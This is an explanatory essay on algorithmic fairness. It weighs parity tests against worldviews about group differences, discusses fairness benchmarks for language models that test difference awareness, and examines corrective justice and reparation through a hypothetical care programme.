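The figures also describe one algorithm at one academic medical centre, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, which adds that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a fairer and more accurate version. The 2019 numbers are therefore a poor guide to the software that hospitals use now. In 2020 Congress asked a federal health research agency to review the use of race in health care algorithms, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*.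 *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* now defines an unbiased algorithm as one where patients with the same score have the same basic needs. The original software fails that standard, but an algorithm that responds fairly to need can meet it whether or not outcome rates are equal.

### Where a gap comes from

Doctors can examine patients to find out whether two groups differ in need, but in hiring and lending, people often disagree about whether a real difference exists. In 2016, the computer scientists Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian proposed that anyone choosing a fairness metric should state which "worldview" they hold on that question.

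Suppose a company wants to hire good salespeople. It can't observe candidates' ability, so it relies on CVs, interviews and test scores. Under the "what you see is what you get" worldview, these measures reflect real ability, so a gap in scores between groups is a gap in ability. Under the rival worldview, measurement makes the groups look more different than they are. People who hold this second view often also assume that "we're all equal", meaning that the groups have the same ability and any measured gap is an error.

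Hertweck and colleagues, in their paper on the moral justification of parity, object that "we're all equal" can mean equal in potential or equal in ability. They distinguish the potential people are born with, the ability they have realised by the time they apply, and the ability the company measures. Measurement bias makes measured ability differ from actual ability. "Life's bias" is their term for whatever leads people of equal potential to end up with different abilities, such as schools, money and family connections. If members of one group had to take odd jobs while others did unpaid internships, they may now be worse at selling despite having equal potential, and an accurate test will show it.

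The distinction matters because the same gap can come from inaccurate records or from a real difference that may be unjust. Suppose a bank's records show that women repay loans less reliably than men. The records could be wrong because clerks give men more time before recording a payment as late. Or they could be right because women are more often single parents and find it harder to repay, which may be unjust.

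Friedler and colleagues' framework supports parity when the groups have equal ability and measurement distorts it. Hertweck and colleagues extend this with the moral argument that people aren't responsible for other people's errors in measuring them, or for the circumstances they grew up in, so neither should keep them from getting a job. This leads to a candidate rule that parity is required if and only if the groups have equal innate potential and there is either measurement bias or *unjust* life's bias.

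Two auditors who agree on every fact can still apply the rule differently if they disagree about what counts as "unjust". Some philosophers think that parents do nothing unjust by reading their children bedtime stories, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and leads to differences in test scores. Luck egalitarians disagree, because they think that nobody should be worse off through bad luck, and no child chooses their parents.

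### Two counterexamples

Hertweck and colleagues then reject the rule. It is an "if and only if" claim, and they offer a counterexample to each direction.

In one example, a severe congenital disorder causes great pain and an early death. Every child has the same risk at conception, but pollution during pregnancy increases it. Because of discrimination, mothers in a "green" group are poorer than mothers in an "orange" group and more often live beside chemical factories, so their children have the disorder more often. An expensive therapy given to the mother during pregnancy cures the disorder but leaves the child with a migraine about once a month. A test predicts with perfect accuracy which children will have the disorder.

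The rule requires equal treatment rates here because the groups have equal potential and an unjust cause has made them differ. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 green children and 10 of 1,000 orange children will have the disorder. Treating exactly those 30 children would violate parity. Treating 10 from each group would satisfy it but leave 10 green children to suffer and die young, while treating 20 from each would give 10 healthy orange children migraines with no benefit.

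Hertweck and colleagues argue that nobody has even a weak claim against the accurate decisions, because each child is better off being treated if they have the disorder and untreated if they don't. Any departure from those decisions would harm someone without helping anyone. The argument doesn't depend on weighing one person's loss against another's gain, so people who reject utilitarianism can accept it too.

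This counterexample succeeds. Hertweck and colleagues argue that it is not a special case just because the therapy harms people who don't need it. Many of the outcomes in this debate can also do harm, since a student can be worse off at a university that is too demanding. The result also holds if the therapy is scarce. With only 15 courses of treatment for the 30 children, giving each an equal chance means treating about 10 green and 5 orange children. Under parity, an orange child with the disorder would have twice the chance of a green one.

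The rule goes wrong because it was designed with hiring in mind. In hiring, injustice lowers a group's qualifications and therefore its share of the jobs, and parity restores some of that share. In the pollution case, injustice raises a group's need, and accurate decisions already give the group more. Restricting the rule to cases in which injustice has reduced a group's share of a benefit doesn't quite work either. Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, describe a costly drug that is less effective in people with type 2 diabetes, which is more common in marginalised communities partly because of injustice. If the drug did nothing for people with diabetes, equalising the treatment rates would waste it. If it still helps them a little, the case is harder, because they have some claim to it.

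The other counterexample is meant to show that parity can be required even when there is no injustice or mismeasurement. After a flood, software decides where to send rescue drones. Most orange people live in the crowded city and most green people in the suburbs, because of a mild and innocent preference for living near their own group. A drone saves more people in the city, so software that maximises the number of lives saved will mostly ignore the suburbs. Hertweck and colleagues think this is unfair because everyone needs rescue equally, and nobody should have to die because they live in a sparsely populated area. They say rescue should be more balanced, though not perfectly equal, since the number of lives saved also matters.

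They admit that this example is less robust. Suppose that 1,000 green people are stranded in the suburbs and 1,000 orange people in the city, and that each of 55 drones can save ten people in the city or one in the suburbs. Sending every drone to the city saves 550 people. Parity requires sending 5 drones to the city and 50 to the suburbs, which saves 50 people from each group and lets 450 more people drown. Few would accept those extra deaths, so the example supports parity only as one consideration among several.

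Green and orange people are also probably the wrong groups to compare. If 300 of the green people lived in the city, the software could save 275 people from each group without sending any drones to the suburbs. Parity would hold exactly, but the people in the suburbs would have the same complaint as before, because the unfairness is to people who are hard to reach, whatever group they belong to.

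Both examples fit the simpler principle that rates should be equal when the groups have equal claims to the outcome. Everyone stranded by the flood has the same need, but the children in the pollution case have different needs. An unjust cause matters if it changes what people can claim, as it may in hiring, but it doesn't always change this. Hertweck and colleagues reach a related conclusion, that the cause of a gap can't by itself determine whether rates should be equal, and that an auditor must also consider how the decisions affect people's welfare.

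### How large a gap can real differences justify?

If the groups really do differ, an auditor may want to know how far apart the outcome rates can reasonably be. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, propose that the gap in decisions shouldn't exceed the gap in whatever the decision is supposed to track. For a yes-or-no decision, disparity amplification occurs when

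|outcome rate for A − outcome rate for B| > |true base rate for A − true base rate for B|

The true base rate may differ from the recorded one. In the care programme, need differs by 25 percentage points, so the lottery's 13.3-point gap does not amplify the difference.

This gives each worldview a matching test. If the groups are equal, the right-hand side is zero, and demographic parity is the only way to avoid amplification. If the records are accurate, equalized odds is enough, because the formula in the previous section shows that a system satisfying it can't have a larger gap in outcome rates than in base rates. If the records are biased, though, a system can satisfy equalized odds and still amplify the true disparity.

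Yeom and Tschantz also calculate how much parity limits accuracy when the groups' true base rates differ. Accuracy averaged over the two groups can be at most 1 minus half the gap between those rates, which is 87.5% for the care programme. A programme with enough places could reach that figure by admitting all 250 patients in need in group A and 250 of the 500 in need in group B, leaving the other 250 without care.

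The criterion has an obvious weakness, because it ignores the direction of the gap. If the programme admitted 267 patients from group A and 133 from group B, the gap would still be 13.3 points and would not count as amplification, even though group B has twice the need. Yeom and Tschantz don't present the criterion as a full definition of fairness. They accept that it misses some kinds of discrimination, and that amplifying a disparity in an oppressed group's favour can be a fair way to correct historical wrongs. Since true base rates are usually unobservable, they use the criterion mainly to choose between other tests, and treat a failed test as a reason to investigate.

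The philosopher Wilfried Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, separates the fairness of a procedure from the justice of its results. He argues that equal predictive values are the only formal test of whether a procedure discriminates. Under this test, a bank's predictions should be right equally often for women and men, both among the people it predicts will default and among those it predicts will repay. When the bank decides, he reasons, it has only a prediction of who will repay, so the risk that matters is that the prediction is wrong.

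Results must then meet two demands of distributive justice. First, the burdens on individuals must be proportionate, with attention to the worst-off, because a bad credit rating does more damage to somebody with a low income. Second, the overall distribution in society must be just. Hinsch thinks this suggests proportional representation in groups that hold power, such as senior managers, since their decisions affect everyone. This standard resembles demographic parity, but it applies to society rather than to a piece of software.

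He rejects "group fairness" because it would mean that a group could be treated unfairly when none of its members had been. That is a good objection to treating parity as a right that groups hold, but it doesn't rule out comparing groups to find out whether individuals have been wronged.

Hinsch's test and Yeom and Tschantz's can conflict sharply. Suppose that 55% of group A and 45% of group B would repay a loan, and that a weak model approves 75% of group A and 25% of group B:

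| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 550 of 1,000 | 450 of 1,000 |
| Approved | 750 | 250 |
| Would repay, of those approved | 450 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Would repay, of those refused | 100 of 250 (40%) | 300 of 750 (40%) |

The predictive values are equal, so the model passes Hinsch's test, but it turns a difference of 10 points into a difference of 50. Hinsch can say that the result is unjust even though the procedure is fair. That distinction seems odd here, since the groups barely differ and most of the gap comes from the model's poor predictions.

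His test also depends on what the model predicts. Obermeyer and colleagues note that spending looked like an effective proxy for health by some measures of predictive accuracy. An auditor who checked predictive values for spending could have missed the problem that checking for illness revealed.

### Which factors an auditor may control for

Many people accept unequal rates if the difference comes from something relevant. A common way to check for this is conditional parity, which compares people from different groups who share some "legitimate" characteristic:

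P(outcome | group A, x) = P(outcome | group B, x)

where x might be a good credit history. The care programme's lottery satisfies this when x is need, because 53% of the patients in need get a place in both groups.

The difficulty is choosing x. Hertweck and Heitz (2021), in *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making*, discuss clerks who are more lenient with men's repayment deadlines. A woman with the same credit history as a man is then a safer borrower, because she met stricter deadlines. If women with a given history repay 90% of the time and men 80%, lending to both at the same rate puts women at a disadvantage. Controlling for credit history hides this bias because the clerks' leniency has already made men's histories look better.

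The same thing happened with the care-management software. It applied one cut-off to everybody, so Black and White patients with the same predicted spending had the same chance of automatic identification. Conditional parity held exactly when predicted spending was the control, even though the Black patients were considerably sicker than the White patients they were compared with. An auditor who controlled for illness instead would have found a gap in identification rates. Auditors therefore need to justify each factor they control for, and a general statement that they adjusted for relevant differences isn't enough.

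Hertweck and Heitz suggest two conditions for full parity. Unjust circumstances must have caused differences that would lead to unjust decisions, and equalising the rates must at least not harm the disadvantaged group. The second condition rules out withholding the cure from green children, but it doesn't rule out giving orange children needless migraines. A better condition would be that equalising the rates doesn't harm anyone pointlessly.

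Loi and colleagues offer a test for the factors themselves by comparing two ways of deciding where to send police patrols. One forecasts crime from historical records, and the other uses cameras, spread evenly across the city, to locate crimes in progress. Both send more patrols to minority neighbourhoods and expose innocent residents to more stops and searches. Many people still find the forecasts less fair, and Loi and colleagues think the reason is that the forecasts are informative only because of past injustice.

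To apply the test, an auditor works out why a piece of evidence predicts the outcome and whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice. If it is, the auditor considers whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the injustice. Historical crime records often fail the test. In their account, segregation and the refusal of mortgages to minority areas led to poor schools, unemployment and concentrated poverty, which led to more crime. Without those policies, a neighbourhood's past crime would be a much weaker predictor of its future crime. But records of pickpocketing at a busy station pass, because crowds would attract thieves in a just society too.

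When evidence fails this test, Loi and colleagues recommend more caution about using it to punish or restrict people, but they count the failure as an extra reason to use it for support. Low income and unstable housing predict that a treatment will go badly, because patients miss appointments or have nowhere to store their medicine. A hospital shouldn't refuse them treatment for this reason, but it could use the same information to offer transport or help with housing. The diabetes case is different because the drug would be less effective in those patients' bodies even in a just world, and help with appointments wouldn't change that.

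One objection is that nobody knows what a just world would be like. Loi and colleagues reply that the test requires only reasonable confidence, and that some cases are easy. Witnesses there would still see suspects running away, for example, while postcodes would probably stop predicting who repays a loan. This reply is fair, but many disputed factors are harder to judge. Loi and colleagues' suggestion that previous convictions might lose their predictive value in a just world is much more speculative.

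The test is also limited to detecting evidence that is informative because of injustice, so it misses evidence that injustice has made less accurate. Spending on care, for example, passes the test because it would predict illness better if everyone had equal access to care, yet relying on it led to one of the best-known cases of algorithmic bias. An auditor therefore still has to check the measurements.

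### When language models should treat groups differently

Developers of language models must also choose between treating groups identically and responding to differences between them. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for these models and found that in 32 of them, identical treatment was the ideal. They built a benchmark of 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of each set's questions and treats them alike in the rest.

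Four of the sets are descriptive, meaning they concern facts. One question is which item a shop that bans headwear might refuse to let a job candidate wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the cap, because American employers have to make reasonable allowances for religion. The other four sets are normative and depend on values, with questions such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume contest.

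Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on older fairness benchmarks but rarely exceeded 0.75 on this one. Instructions to avoid bias usually made models worse at recognising real differences. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was.

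Newer models still have difficulty recognising when different treatment is warranted. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that models have this ability but default to equal treatment because it is the simpler rule. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, first decide whether a situation called for different treatment and then answer the question. On the four normative sets, this method scored best at recognising warranted differences in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and set.

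That score covers only the questions where different treatment is right, so a model can raise it by distinguishing between groups on every question. Several nearly did. Different treatment was right for half the questions in each set, but GPT-5.6-Luna judged it right for 97% of the questions about occupations and 11% of those about cultural appropriation. On two of the sets, giving the models the correct judgement for the first step made little difference to their final answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method moves part of the problem to an earlier step.

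The benchmark's answers are also open to dispute. In the set on occupations, the answer scored as correct is to make more effort to recruit Black management analysts, because Black Americans are underrepresented in that job. This treats an unequal rate as enough reason to act, whatever its cause, and no option lets a model answer that it depends. Wang and colleagues accept that people with other values may reject the normative sets, and advise users to pick the ones that suit their purpose.

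### Matching the test to the cause

A gap can have more than one cause. Injustice may have made Black patients sicker, and the spending records understated how sick they were. An auditor of that software would need a better measure of illness than spending to compare the rates for equally ill patients.

| Cause of the gap | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| The groups differ in need, and the records are accurate | Equal rates among people with the same need |
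| Injustice has increased one group's need | Equal rates among people with the same need; any repair is a separate question |
| The records understate one group's need or ability | A better measure; until there is one, demographic parity if there is good reason to think the groups are equal |
| Injustice has lowered one group's qualifications | Demographic parity, if equalising the rates would not harm people pointlessly |
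| The groups differ in something relevant for innocent reasons | Conditional parity, controlling for that factor |
| Everyone has an equal claim, but some people are harder to reach | Equal rates for people who are easy and hard to reach, weighed against the total number helped |
| The evidence is informative only because of injustice | The counterfactual test, before anyone uses the evidence to impose a penalty |

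## What is owed for past wrongs

Two groups can have equal claims to an outcome and receive it at equal rates, while one of them is still owed something more because an institution mistreated it in the past. This is the other case Andrews and colleagues raise against demographic parity. They mention corrective justice in only one clause and don't say how much more the group should get, from whom, or for how long.

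### What corrective justice requires

In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Cleveland State University's online *Book 5*), Aristotle separates correcting wrongs from distributing common goods. In distribution, shares should be proportional to something, such as what each partner put into a business. After a wrong, the judge ignores such differences. It "makes no difference whether a good man has defrauded a bad man" or the reverse. The judge considers only the injury and uses the wrongdoer's gain to make good the victim's loss, so that each has as much as before.

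Aristotle also points out that a theft between equals creates a gap twice as large as the amount the thief has to return. If two people have ten coins each and one takes four from the other, they end up with fourteen and six, a gap of eight, but the thief has to return only four.

Modern accounts come largely from the philosophy of tort law, which covers lawsuits over injuries and other private wrongs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, Ernest Weinrib uses Aristotle's idea to explain why a particular defendant pays a particular plaintiff in these lawsuits, a feature that economic theories miss. If the lawsuits were only meant to discourage carelessness and support the injured, the state could fine careless drivers and run a separate fund for victims. Weinrib explains the direct payment by arguing that what the defendant did and what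 the plaintiff suffered are a single wrong.

In a later version of his theory, Jules Coleman says that whoever was responsible for a wrongful act has the duty to reverse its effects. John Gardner compares repair to keeping a promise late. Someone who promised to meet a friend for lunch at noon but can't get there in time should still turn up at 12:15, because the reasons for going still apply.

These theories can disagree about what an institution should do. Suppose the hypothetical care programme wrongly rejected a patient from group B who has since died. On Weinrib's account, admitting someone else from group B doesn't correct that wrong, because the new patient isn't the person who was wronged. On Gardner's account, admitting the new patient might be the next best thing.

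A claim of corrective justice normally needs a wrong, someone responsible for it, someone who suffered it, and a loss to repair. An outcome rate of 20% for one year doesn't show whether the programme ever broke its own rules, who set them, which patients suffered, or what those patients lost.

### The shortfall

Suppose that the care programme screened 1,000 patients from each group every year for ten years. It admitted 20% of group A but, because of prejudice, only 10% of group B. Assume for now that the groups had equal need and that a fair programme would have admitted 20% of both. Group B got 1,000 places over the decade instead of 2,000, so it is 1,000 places short. The programme's options for the next ten years include these:

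| Group A's rate | Group B's rate | Rate ratio | Group B's shortfall after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 25% | 0.8 | 500 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 0 |

A programme that selected both groups at equal rates would pass an audit every year but never reduce the past shortfall. Closing the shortfall in ten years takes 100 extra places a year for group B, which raises its rate to 30% and fails the four-fifths threshold. An auditor who saw only those rates would conclude that the programme was favouring group B, and couldn't tell whether the reason was redress or prejudice against group A. If the programme kept the ratio of group A's rate to group B's at 0.8, closing the shortfall would take twenty years.

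Pooling the years doesn't solve the problem. Over the first decade, the pooled rates are 20% and 10%, a ratio of 0.5. After fifteen more years, all at parity, group A has had 5,000 places and group B 4,000, out of 25,000 patients screened in each group. The pooled ratio has risen to 0.8 because the totals have grown, but group B is still 1,000 places short and none of the debt has been repaid. An auditor who wants to track the debt should therefore count the missing places.

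The figure of 1,000 also depends on what a fair programme would have done. The biased programme filled 300 places a year, and it may never have had money for more:

| What a fair programme would have done | Places for group B over ten years | Group B's shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Filled 400 places a year, with equal need | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Filled 300 places a year, with equal need | 1,500 | 500 |
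| Filled 300 places a year, with twice the need in group B | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The middle row is Aristotle's case of the coins. Group A received 1,000 more places than group B, but only 500 of them should have gone to group B. If the programme still has 300 places a year, returning those 500 over ten years means admitting 200 patients from group B and 100 from group A each year, which reverses the original disparity.

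### Rectification and reparation

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick made history central to his theory of justice in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his view, people are entitled to whatever they acquired fairly or received through fair transfers, however unequal the result. When someone has broken those rules, a principle of rectification aims to give people what they would probably have had without the injustice. The theory gives no special standing to equal outcome rates.

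Nozick knew that the records are rarely good enough to work this out, so he suggested a rough rule of thumb. If the people who are worst off now are the most likely to be victims of past injustice or their descendants, society might be arranged to benefit the worst-off group as much as possible. He conceded that this particular rule might be implausible, but a theory so opposed to redistribution could still lead to something close to maximin.

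In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Black Reparations*, Bernard Boxill and J. Angelo Corlett distinguish reparation from restitution and compensation, which people often confuse with it. Restitution returns something to its owner, as when somebody hands back a lost wallet. Compensation makes up for a loss, whether or not anyone did wrong, as insurance does. Reparation responds to a wrong. A thief who returns a stolen bicycle has made restitution, but may still owe for what the owner lost while it was gone. A thief who has wrecked the bicycle can't make restitution, but can pay for another one.

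Boxill and Corlett also insist that reparation doesn't aim to make people equal. Putting people where they would have been without a wrong can leave them better or worse off than others. In the care programme, parity would repair the wrong only if a fair programme would have produced equal totals.

Boxill and Corlett mainly discuss slavery in the United States, where the wrongdoers and their immediate victims are dead. One argument for reparations is that Black Americans today have inherited their ancestors' unpaid claims, just as people inherit other property. Another is that Black Americans today have been harmed themselves. After 1865, American governments failed to protect freed people's rights and failed to compensate them, which Boxill and Corlett count as separate wrongs. If someone wrongly breaks your arm and refuses to pay the $100 he owes you for it, you might go untreated for a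 month and suffer a further $1,000 of harm, for which you would also have a claim. Children whose parents remained poor because nobody compensated them have a similar claim for the harm they suffered themselves.

Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò's *Reconsidering Reparations* (2022) instead treats reparation as a forward-looking project of building a just world order. Táíwò uses the history of slavery and colonialism to decide who should bear the costs of building it and who should benefit first. This avoids calculating where everybody would be if history had gone differently. For the care programme, this approach would favour rebuilding the referral system over counting missing places, and group B's history would be a reason to start in its neighbourhoods.

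### Compounding injustice

An institution can also make an old wrong worse without having committed it. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman calls this compounding injustice. In one of her examples, an insurer charges victims of domestic abuse higher premiums because they are more likely to be injured again. The prediction may be accurate, but the insurer is using the wrong done to the victims as a reason to disadvantage them further. Hellman thinks there is a moral reason not to do this, though other considerations can outweigh it.

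Her principle doesn't require an institution to repair a past wrong, so it demands less than corrective justice. But it also applies to institutions that had no part in the original wrong. Suppose other hospitals had refused for years to test group B's patients. The care programme wouldn't have to make up for those refusals, but it would compound the injustice if it turned the patients away because their records were sparse.

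False records can have the same effect. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* describes how American lenders refused qualified Black applicants and marked them as likely defaulters. A model that learns from those records will refuse similar applicants. Better data would help here, but not in Hellman's insurance example, where the insurer's data are already right.

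The principle is hard to apply because injustice affects schooling, health and savings, so almost any decision based on qualifications or risk compounds some injustice. An employer who needs a qualified engineer can't ignore qualifications just because some candidates went to bad schools. The principle is more useful for choosing between two workable procedures than as a ban, and it doesn't by itself determine how much accuracy or money an institution should give up.

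### Algorithmic reparation

Davis, Williams and Yang (2021), in *Algorithmic Reparation*, apply the idea of repair to software. They criticize research on fair machine learning for "algorithmic idealism", meaning writing software as though society already rewarded merit and only a few biases remained to be removed. They would replace the goal of equal treatment with the goal of directing resources to people from whom society has systematically withheld them. *The Injustice of Fairness* (Davis and Williams, 2026) makes the case at book length.

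*Algorithmic Reparation* (2021) gives the example of a recruitment tool that Amazon developed in 2014. The company trained it on ten years of its own employment data, which came from a mostly male workforce. Although the tool ignored applicants' stated gender, it gave lower scores to people who had attended women's colleges or belonged to women's organisations. Amazon tried to fix this but eventually abandoned the tool. A reparative version would openly use gender to raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants, and might lower the scores associated with stereotypes of White masculinity.

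Removing the penalty for attending a women's college makes the scores more accurate, and it can be justified without a theory of reparation. Raising women's scores above what their qualifications predict is a separate correction that gives women a preference, and it needs a further argument.

Davis and colleagues argue that oppression works through institutions, language and habits, so the legal model of an identifiable culprit and an identifiable victim rarely fits. They therefore don't require either to be identified, which lets them address harms that no lawsuit could reach but gives up much of what distinguishes repair from redistribution. Without a specified loss, nobody can work out when Amazon would have done enough. They describe their aim as equity based on need, which makes the proposal closer to distributive than to corrective justice. That may be a good reason to adopt it, but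 then need has to justify the preference, and the preference should end when the need ends.

Some theorists object to using "reparation" for structural harms. In *Redress and worldmaking*, Zhang (2023) compares approaches to algorithmic reparations in housing and notes that philosophers disagree about what reparations are.

### Who receives, who pays and how much

Extra places in the care programme may not go to the people it wronged. Over the decade, it screened 10,000 patients from group B and rejected 9,000 of them. A fair programme with 400 places a year would have admitted 1,000 of those 9,000. If the records don't show which 1,000, each rejected patient has a one in nine chance of having lost a place. Admitting 30% of next year's applicants helps none of the rejected patients unless they apply again.

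The programme can partly answer this by tracing the patients it rejected and reassessing them first. The rest of the answer depends on who counts as having suffered the wrong. Tort law defines this narrowly. If a careless driver damages the only bridge to an island, the island's shops lose customers but usually can't sue, because they don't own the bridge. Boxill and Corlett read John Locke as allowing a wider range of claims, so that a child who grows up in poverty because somebody murdered her father may have her own claim against the murderer. By analogy, a family that went into debt to look after a rejected patient might have a claim, but a new applicant from group B unaffected by the wrong would not.

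Claims across generations also face what philosophers call the non-identity problem. If slavery had never happened, different people would have met and had children, and today's descendants wouldn't exist, so it is hard to say that slavery made them worse off than they would have been. Boxill and Corlett reply by counting only wrongs that continued after a person's conception, such as a government's refusal to compensate her parents. In a special issue that *Legacies of Historical Injustice* introduces, David Heyd argues that shifting the claim from individuals to the group doesn't avoid the problem. The problem doesn't arise for a programme that wronged its patients over the past ten years, since those patients already existed.

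The people who lose places may be innocent. If the programme has only 300 places and returns 50 a year to group B, each year 50 patients from group A miss out on places they would have had under an equal split. Some of them would have been children when the programme was discriminating.

Locke considered a similar case, in which the victor in a just war claims damages from the estates of the people who attacked him. The attackers' children aren't paying for their fathers' crimes, because part of each estate was never the father's to leave. The argument works reasonably well for inherited money but is much less convincing for medical care, since a sick patient from group A has a claim based on need that does not depend on the earlier discrimination. Locke says that the victor must give way if the children would otherwise starve. A similar limit here would favour adding places over taking them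 from patients who need them.

Another reply is that the institution owes the debt, and an institution can be responsible without every member being guilty. Boxill and Corlett apply this to the United States government, and suggest a permanent tax of perhaps 3% on every income. The Blog of the APA's *Reparations What Does Benefiting Have to Do with It* (2023) also puts the responsibility on the state, which it argues "has culpably and unequally benefited its citizens along racial lines". Spreading the cost among taxpayers means that no single patient loses a place, and it doesn't make all taxpayers blameworthy. But a tax on every income would also make the victims help pay for their own repair.

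Measuring the loss is harder than counting 1,000 places. Of two patients who each lost a place, one might have paid $5,000 for private treatment and recovered, while the other went without and lost a job. David Miller, in the same special issue as Heyd, asks when the way victims respond to an injustice should affect how much they get. Over centuries, the calculation becomes far more speculative. The legal scholar Boris Bittker wrote that no science could model what the United States would have been like if Black people had arrived as voluntary immigrants.

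Uncertainty about how much is owed doesn't justify providing nothing. If the programme's shortfall is between 500 and 1,000 places, it can provide 500 while the rest is debated. A range that includes zero is a more serious problem, because it is unclear whether anything is owed at all.

### Can a claim expire?

Jeremy Waldron has argued that changed circumstances can end an injustice, which Waldron calls supersession. *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* (Waldron 2004) gives the example of several groups on a plain, each with its own waterhole. One group forces its way into another's waterhole out of greed, which is unjust. Then a drought dries up every other waterhole nearby. The intruders now have a right to share the water because they would die without it, so their presence is no longer an injustice. The passage of time alone wouldn't be enough to change this.

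He applies the argument to New Zealand, where his ancestors were settlers. The British Crown bought more than half of the country's land from one Maori tribe for just over £14,750. The population is now about twenty times what it was in 1840, most people live in cities, and farming has changed greatly. He thinks it very unlikely that justice still requires the old distribution of land.

Boxill and Corlett reply that this defeats at most the claim to restitution. The intruders may be entitled to stay at the waterhole, but they still owe something for the harm they did before the drought. Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, also separates the two kinds of claim. Waldron seems to leave room for this, since he treats compensation for the original wrong as a separate question and accepts that apologies and at least symbolic compensation may be due. The disagreement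 is then about how much compensation is owed and whether the wrong has stopped. Douglas Sanderson argues that it hasn't, because Indigenous people still suffer wrongs of the same kind (summarised in Turtle Talk's *Douglas Sanderson’s “Against Supercession”*, 2011).

The care programme could face a situation like the drought. Suppose that an epidemic doubles the need in group A while the programme still owes group B 1,000 places. Withholding places from the newly sick to give them to group B would be cruel, so group B's claim to those particular places may lapse. But the programme still discriminated for ten years, and it could still pay money to the patients it rejected.

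### When a selection system is the wrong instrument

That example also shows that repair needn't take the same form as the loss. A place is worth little to someone who has recovered and nothing to someone who has died. Money can reach more of the people affected, including families. An apology can acknowledge that the programme treated patients as less deserving of care, which neither money nor places do on their own. Boxill and Corlett also include non-monetary measures, such as removing Confederate names and images from official public spaces and teaching an accurate history of slavery.

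Selection is a better way to make up for a past wrong when an institution refused people something they can still use and can now add places. It is less suitable when mistakes harm outsiders. *Algorithmic Reparation* suggests that courts could require a higher risk score before treating a Black defendant as dangerous, to make up for over-policing. If a court releases 100 more defendants who each have a 40% chance of reoffending, about 60 people will avoid needless detention, but about 40 will commit further offences. Their victims had no part in the over-policing, and some may have suffered from it themselves. Correcting the risk scores for biased arrest data would be easier to defend than accepting extra risk as repayment.

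Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues more broadly that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, so we should examine the organisation that uses it. For example, adjusting the care programme's scores won't help patients whose doctors never refer them. Algorithms may be more useful for estimating what is owed than for providing it. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, cite work that uses them to estimate the cost of housing reparations.

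### What laypeople think

Lima and colleagues also tested how the public reacts to software that favours marginalised groups. They ran two experiments with 1,193 American residents recruited online. In one, 598 people read about an algorithm that helps companies decide whom to interview. In the other, 595 read about one that helps courts decide whom to release on bail.

Each participant read one of four descriptions of an algorithm. The "affirmative" algorithm was more likely to recommend members of historically marginalised groups than similar people from other groups. The "discriminatory" one favoured historically privileged groups in the same way. The "fair" one was equally likely to recommend similar people from any group, and a control version left this information out. Participants didn't see these labels. They rated the algorithm's fairness and objectivity, how much they trusted it,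 and whether they supported its use.

In both experiments, people rated the fair algorithm above the affirmative and discriminatory ones on all four measures. For hiring, they rated the affirmative algorithm above the discriminatory one. For bail, they rated the two about equally, and both below the control.

These averages varied somewhat with participants' politics and race. In the hiring experiment, more liberal participants trusted and supported the affirmative algorithm more, while race made no significant difference. In the bail experiment, non-White participants rated it more highly than White participants did on every measure, while political leaning made no significant difference. Gender made no significant difference in either experiment. The political and racial effects were small, accounting for about 2% to 3% of the variation in ratings, compared with roughly 14% to 24% for the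 type of algorithm.

Before describing the algorithm, Lima and colleagues had some participants read two paragraphs explaining that companies or courts had long discriminated against certain groups. This had no significant effect on their ratings. In the hiring experiment, the researchers recruited these participants a week after the others, so that comparison wasn't fully randomised. The researchers think people disagree because they have different beliefs about who is marginalised. Liberal participants named more marginalised groups when asked, but this is only a correlation, and political views could explain both their ratings and the groups they named.

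The sample was two-thirds White and leaned slightly liberal, so the averages may not match those of the whole country. The results also have limited bearing on parity or repair. The "fair" algorithm treated similar people alike, which can produce very unequal outcome rates if the groups differ. The descriptions were about society's treatment of whole groups, and nobody was asked about a company that had wrongly rejected particular applicants and now proposed to interview them first. People who dislike a general preference might well accept that remedy.

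### Before calling a gap a debt

An auditor who suspects that an institution owes a group something needs a record of the wrong, such as a written policy, a stricter cut-off for group B, or files showing that the programme rejected patients from group B while admitting equally sick patients from group A. A low rate in the past isn't enough, because the group might have had less need. The record should also cover how many places the programme could have filled, since that determines whether the shortfall is 500 or 1,000.

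The next step is to find out how the past wrong is connected to any present gap. Suppose that this year the programme admits 200 patients from group A and 160 from group B, again with equal need. If 30 of the 40 missing places are due to doctors who stopped referring the sickest patients in group B after years of refusals, the programme owes group B 30 more places. If the other 10 are missing because group B lives further away, a shuttle bus may be a good idea, but it wouldn't be repayment for the past wrong. The programme still owes the original 1,000 places even if the present gap disappears.

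Someone also has to be held responsible for the wrong. The programme isn't released just because the staff who committed it have left, since an institution can keep its obligations, such as loans, when its members change. But if an insurer wrote the discriminatory rule and the programme had to apply it, the insurer may owe most of the repair. The law could also prevent the programme from giving group B priority for extra places while still allowing payments to the individuals it rejected.

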